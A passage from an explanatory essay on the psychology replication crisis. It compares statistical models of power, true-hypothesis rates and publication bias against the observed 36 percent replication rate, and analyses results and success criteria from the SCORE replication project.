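Neither scenario fits the data. The failed replications are in the original direction too often for all of them to come from zero effects, and not often enough for all of them to come from real effects that the replications narrowly missed. A mixture would produce the observed 73 percent if a little under half of the failures came from zero effects and the rest from real ones. The many very strong successes also require some effects to be much larger than others, which neither scenario allows.

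### Published accounts of the same rate

Wilson and Wixted argue that anyone who reads the 36 percent as a crisis should state a model that supports this reading. In their own model, half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, every true effect is 0.50 standard deviations, the original studies have 50 percent power, and journals print only significant results. Of 1,000 such studies, 250 find a true effect and 25 are false positives, so 91 percent of the significant findings are true.

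With 50 percent power, only estimates above roughly 0.50 are significant, and these average 0.79. A replication with 92 percent power to detect 0.79 has only 63 percent power to detect 0.50. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent of the findings will replicate, although neither the original researchers nor the replicators did anything wrong.

A second version predicts 45 percent by raising the true effect in the original studies to 0.60 while leaving it at 0.50 in the replications. Wilson and Wixted reason that a study is more likely to reach significance if its particular materials happen to help, and that a replication with other materials loses this advantage. They had no way to measure the loss and chose 0.10 because it is half of what is conventionally called a small effect. The 45 percent prediction is just inside the project's confidence interval, while 58 percent is well outside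 it. Wilson and Wixted attribute the remaining gap to questionable research practices, imperfect replications or both.

The 91 percent follows from the assumption that half of the tested hypotheses are true, which Wilson and Wixted chose as the most neutral starting point. If only 10 percent are true and nothing else in the first version changes, 53 percent of the significant findings are true and the predicted replication rate is 34 percent, which is closer to the observed rate than the prediction from either of their versions.

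Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, worked backwards from the observed 36 percent to the combinations of power and share of true hypotheses that could produce it. Because this is one equation with two unknowns, they solved for power at each assumed share of true hypotheses. They let power vary between studies and, based on the median sample sizes, assumed it was 6 to 10 percentage points higher in the replications than in the originals.

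If 5 percent of the tested hypotheses are true, the original studies need about 74 percent power on average, and 42 percent of the positive findings are true. If 20 percent are true, the studies need 48 percent power, and 62 percent of the findings are true. A share below 2.5 percent is impossible because it would require power above 100 percent. Ingre and Nilsonne consider 5 to 20 percent plausible, but the replication rate does not rule out larger shares.

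Their conclusion about selective publication is much firmer. In the plausible range, only 8 to 14 percent of the original tests should have been significant, whereas about 90 percent of published results in psychology are. They calculate that researchers obtained 55 to 98 negative results for each one they published, counting analyses they tried and dropped as well as whole studies that journals rejected. Even if every hypothesis were true and power were 36 percent, the figure would be 16. Every account therefore requires heavy selection, whatever share of hypotheses it assumes to be true. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a similar excess of positive results in newer data, estimating that 89.6 percent of 3,066 results in 200 papers were significant.

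Ingre and Nilsonne compare their results with an analysis by Valen Johnson and colleagues, who fitted a model to the effect sizes in 73 of the project's pairs. Johnson and colleagues estimated that 93 percent of the tested hypotheses were false and that about 700 tests lay behind the 73 published ones. With 75 percent power, the 49 true hypotheses would give 37 significant results. Because the analysis counted P values up to 0.052 as significant, the 651 false ones would give 34. About half of the published positive findings would therefore be true, even though most of the hypotheses were false. The expected replication rate would be about 41 percent, the same as the observed rate in this subset.

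A "false" hypothesis here is one whose effect is zero or negligible. The preferred version of the model gives almost no weight to small nonzero effects, so it has to count them as zero. A version that allows small effects estimates that 89 percent of hypotheses are false, but it fits the data worse. Van Zwet and Goodman's Cochrane model has no zero effects at all. The disagreement over how many findings are true is therefore partly about whether a tiny effect counts as a true finding.

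*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026), the most recent account, assumes that 10 percent of hypotheses are true and that the original studies had 35 percent power. Under these assumptions, 44 percent of the significant findings are true, and a replication power of 75 to 80 percent gives a predicted replication rate of 36 to 38 percent. Pollanen calls the agreement with the observed rate "algebraic consistency within the framework, not independent confirmation" and notes that other combinations of assumptions would fit as well. When 5 to 30 percent of hypotheses are true and original power is 25 to 50 percent, the predicted rates range from 20 to 62 percent.

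| Account | Tested hypotheses that are true | Power of originals | Power of replications | Significant findings that are true | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Wixted, first version | 50% | 50% | 63% | 91% | 58% |
| Wilson and Wixted, second version | 50% | 50% | 49% | 91% | 45% |
| Ingre and Nilsonne, one solution | 10% | 59% | 67% | 52% | 36% (assumed) |
| Johnson and colleagues | 7% | 75% | 75% | 52% | 41% |
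| Pollanen | 10% | 35% | 75% | 44% | 36% |

Sample sizes are a reason to doubt the last row. To raise power from 35 to 75 percent, a replication needs about 2.8 times as many participants as the original. The median degrees of freedom in the project rose only from 54 in the original studies to 68 in the replications, which would raise power from 35 to about 42 percent. With 42 percent power, Pollanen's other assumptions give a replication rate of about 20 percent.

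### Fitting a rate, predicting it and predicting each study

A good fit to a replication rate that is already known is easy to get, and it shows only that a set of assumptions is possible. Ingre and Nilsonne entered the 36 percent rate as a fact, and Johnson and colleagues used the replication results to estimate their model. Pollanen points out that surveys had documented low power in psychology long before 2015, but describes the 10 percent share of true hypotheses as a calibration parameter. Llewelyn's two matches also came after the rate was known.

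A prediction made from the original studies alone is a stronger test because it can fail, as Vu's did in psychology. Vu's prediction succeeded in economics, but that success is less informative because almost any observed rate would have been compatible with the prediction.

The hardest test is to assign the right probability to each study. Suppose one forecaster gives every Open Science Collaboration replication a 35 percent chance of success, while another gives 63 percent to studies with an original P value below 0.001 and 22 percent to the rest. Both predict the same overall rate, but the second has a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.23). Real forecasters would do worse, because these forecasts use the observed rates. Only the second forecaster could help someone decide which findings to rely on.

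### Evidence that separates the accounts

Checking how replication success varies with the original P value can reveal errors in a model that predicts a reasonable overall replication rate. In the first version of Wilson and Wixted's model, 77 percent of studies with a P value of 0.05 have a true effect, compared with 98 percent of studies with a P value of 0.001. But every true effect has the same size, so an estimate with P = 0.05 is about right and one with P = 0.001 is exaggerated. A team that follows the project's sample-size rule therefore recruits too few people to replicate the result with P = 0.001. We calculate that replications would succeed 72 percent of the time after P = 0.05 and 51 percent after P = 0.001.

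The project found the opposite pattern, with far more successes among the strongest originals. Wilson and Wixted applied one average sample size to all replications. This avoids the reversal but still predicts about 49 percent success after an original P value of 0.05. They refer to their earlier, more realistic model, in which effect sizes and power vary. The P values show that a model needs this variation.

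Larger replications also distinguish the accounts, because real but small effects should become significant and zero effects should not. If replications were unlimited in size, all of them would succeed under the first scenario at the start of this section, and about 40 percent would under the second. Many Labs 5 comes close to this test for ten findings from the Open Science Collaboration's project. The median correlation was 0.05 or less. If the effects were real and half as large as the original estimates, it would have been about 0.18, some six standard errors above zero. However, these were replications to which the original authors had objected, so they are not a random sample.

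Wilson and Wixted would not generalise from *Many Labs 2* either. They argue that researchers chose influential and often implausible findings for such projects, and that these were less likely to be true from the start. In their view, the failures to replicate are a serious problem for famous results but weak evidence about ordinary ones.

Differences between fields are useful only if someone measures their causes separately. Pollanen attributes the 61 to 62 percent replication rates in economics and social science to more true hypotheses, or to higher power relative to the false-positive rate. This is reasonable, but the same explanation would fit any other rate. To test it, we would need to estimate the share of true hypotheses in each field independently of its replication rate.

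### Fresh data from 54 journals

The newest large body of data comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to The New York Times (2026), it began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers. Its replications were meant to test human and machine forecasts of which findings would hold up. Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

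The project drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible. Teams took on studies they had the skills and resources to repeat and completed replications of 164 papers, so the final sample is not random. Independent reviewers checked each plan, and the teams registered it before starting. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. The success rates were similar, at 48 and 51 percent respectively.

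The article reports the power the replications achieved but no common sample-size rule. The median power to detect the original estimate was 99.6 percent, and 86 percent of the replications had at least 75 percent power. For results the project could convert to correlations, the median sample size rose from 206 in the original studies to 545 in the replications, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

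| Criterion for success | Papers scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original and replication significant when pooled | 153 | 75% |
| Small Telescopes: replication effect not too small for the original to detect | 157 | 69% |
| Bayesian pooling gives at least moderate evidence of an effect | 153 | 59% |
| Replication estimate inside the 95% prediction interval | 153 | 51% |
| Judgement of the replicating team or coordinators | 153 | 51% |
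| Replication favours the original effect over zero | 153 | 50% |
| Significant in the original direction | 164 | 49% |
| Sceptical P value: replication overcomes a sceptical prior | 132 | 49% |
| Two estimates equivalent or only trivially different | 108 | 45% |
| Sum of the two P values below 0.07 | 133 | 42% |
| Replication estimate inside the original's interval | 157 | 39% |
| Bayes factor above 10 for an effect | 157 | 35% |
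| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | 157 | 29% |

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to treating these comparisons as equal alternatives. The project set a significance level in advance and aimed for high power, so in his view only two comparisons answer its question: whether the replication is significant, and whether the effect sizes are similar.

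The two scenarios for psychology imply different replication rates at SCORE's median power. If all effects are real but 48 percent as large as originally estimated, 59 percent should replicate. If 38 percent are real and as large as originally estimated, 39 percent should replicate. The observed rate is 49 percent (confidence interval 44 to 55), halfway between the two.

Wilson and Wixted's versions give about 76 and 60 percent at the same power. These figures are somewhat too high because a minority of the replications had much less power than the median. But SCORE sampled ordinary papers rather than famous findings, so its shortfall from the predictions is harder to dismiss than that in *Many Labs 2*.

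The article does not list the original P values, so we cannot apply the formulas to each study. We can still calculate what the formulas predict for plausible P values when the replication is 2.6 times as large as the original, which is the ratio of the median sample sizes.

| Original P value | Flat-prior formula | Cochrane distribution | Added-variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 50% | 38% |
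| 0.01 | 88% | 68% | 59% |
| 0.0003 | 98% | 92% | 87% |

The last row combines the median correlation and the median sample size, which may come from different studies. The Cochrane distribution would match the observed 49 percent only if nearly every original result had been borderline, and the flat-prior formula gives too high a prediction even then. The added-variance formula would match if the typical P value were about 0.02, but it uses a stricter threshold than the project did.

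In 16 of the 164 papers (weighted for papers with several claims), the replication was significant in the opposite direction, compared with about four expected if every original effect were zero. This is hard to explain with a model that adds only sampling error to a common true effect. Either some original studies and their replications measured different true effects, or some original studies got the sign wrong and the replications were large enough to reveal it. The second explanation is more likely where replications used existing datasets with many thousands of observations, since these can detect tiny effects of either sign.

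The replication rate ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education, but education had only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between disciplines (P = 0.76). The economics rate is well below the 61 percent in the earlier project on laboratory experiments, though the two rates are compatible because they come from only 24 and 18 studies, respectively.

Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, made predictions for some SCORE studies before the results existed. They received the original findings in May 2022, calculated probabilities for the 17 studies with suitable effect measures, and got the outcomes in January 2023. They tried assuming that true effects centre on zero, on half the original estimate, or on the full estimate.

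The predicted probabilities were for a significant result after pooling each original study with its replication, not for a significant replication alone. In 13 of the 17 studies, the pooled result would have been significant even if the replication estimate had been zero.

| Assumed centre of true effects | SCORE, significant replication | SCORE, significant pooled result | Open Science Collaboration, significant replication | Open Science Collaboration, significant pooled result |
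|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Half the original estimate | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| The original estimate | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The figures are Brier scores. The poor scores for significant replications partly reflect the mismatch between the criteria. Under the third assumption, nearly every forecast was close to 100 percent, so the score of 0.41 means that about 7 of the 17 replications failed.

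Muradchanian and colleagues did not test the formulas of Goodman, van Zwet, Llewelyn or Vu, and 17 studies would have been too few to rank them. The project has since released its data, including the original statistics for the converted effects. Anyone can now use the original result and the replication's sample size to calculate the probability of replication under each formula, and compare it with the replication's result.
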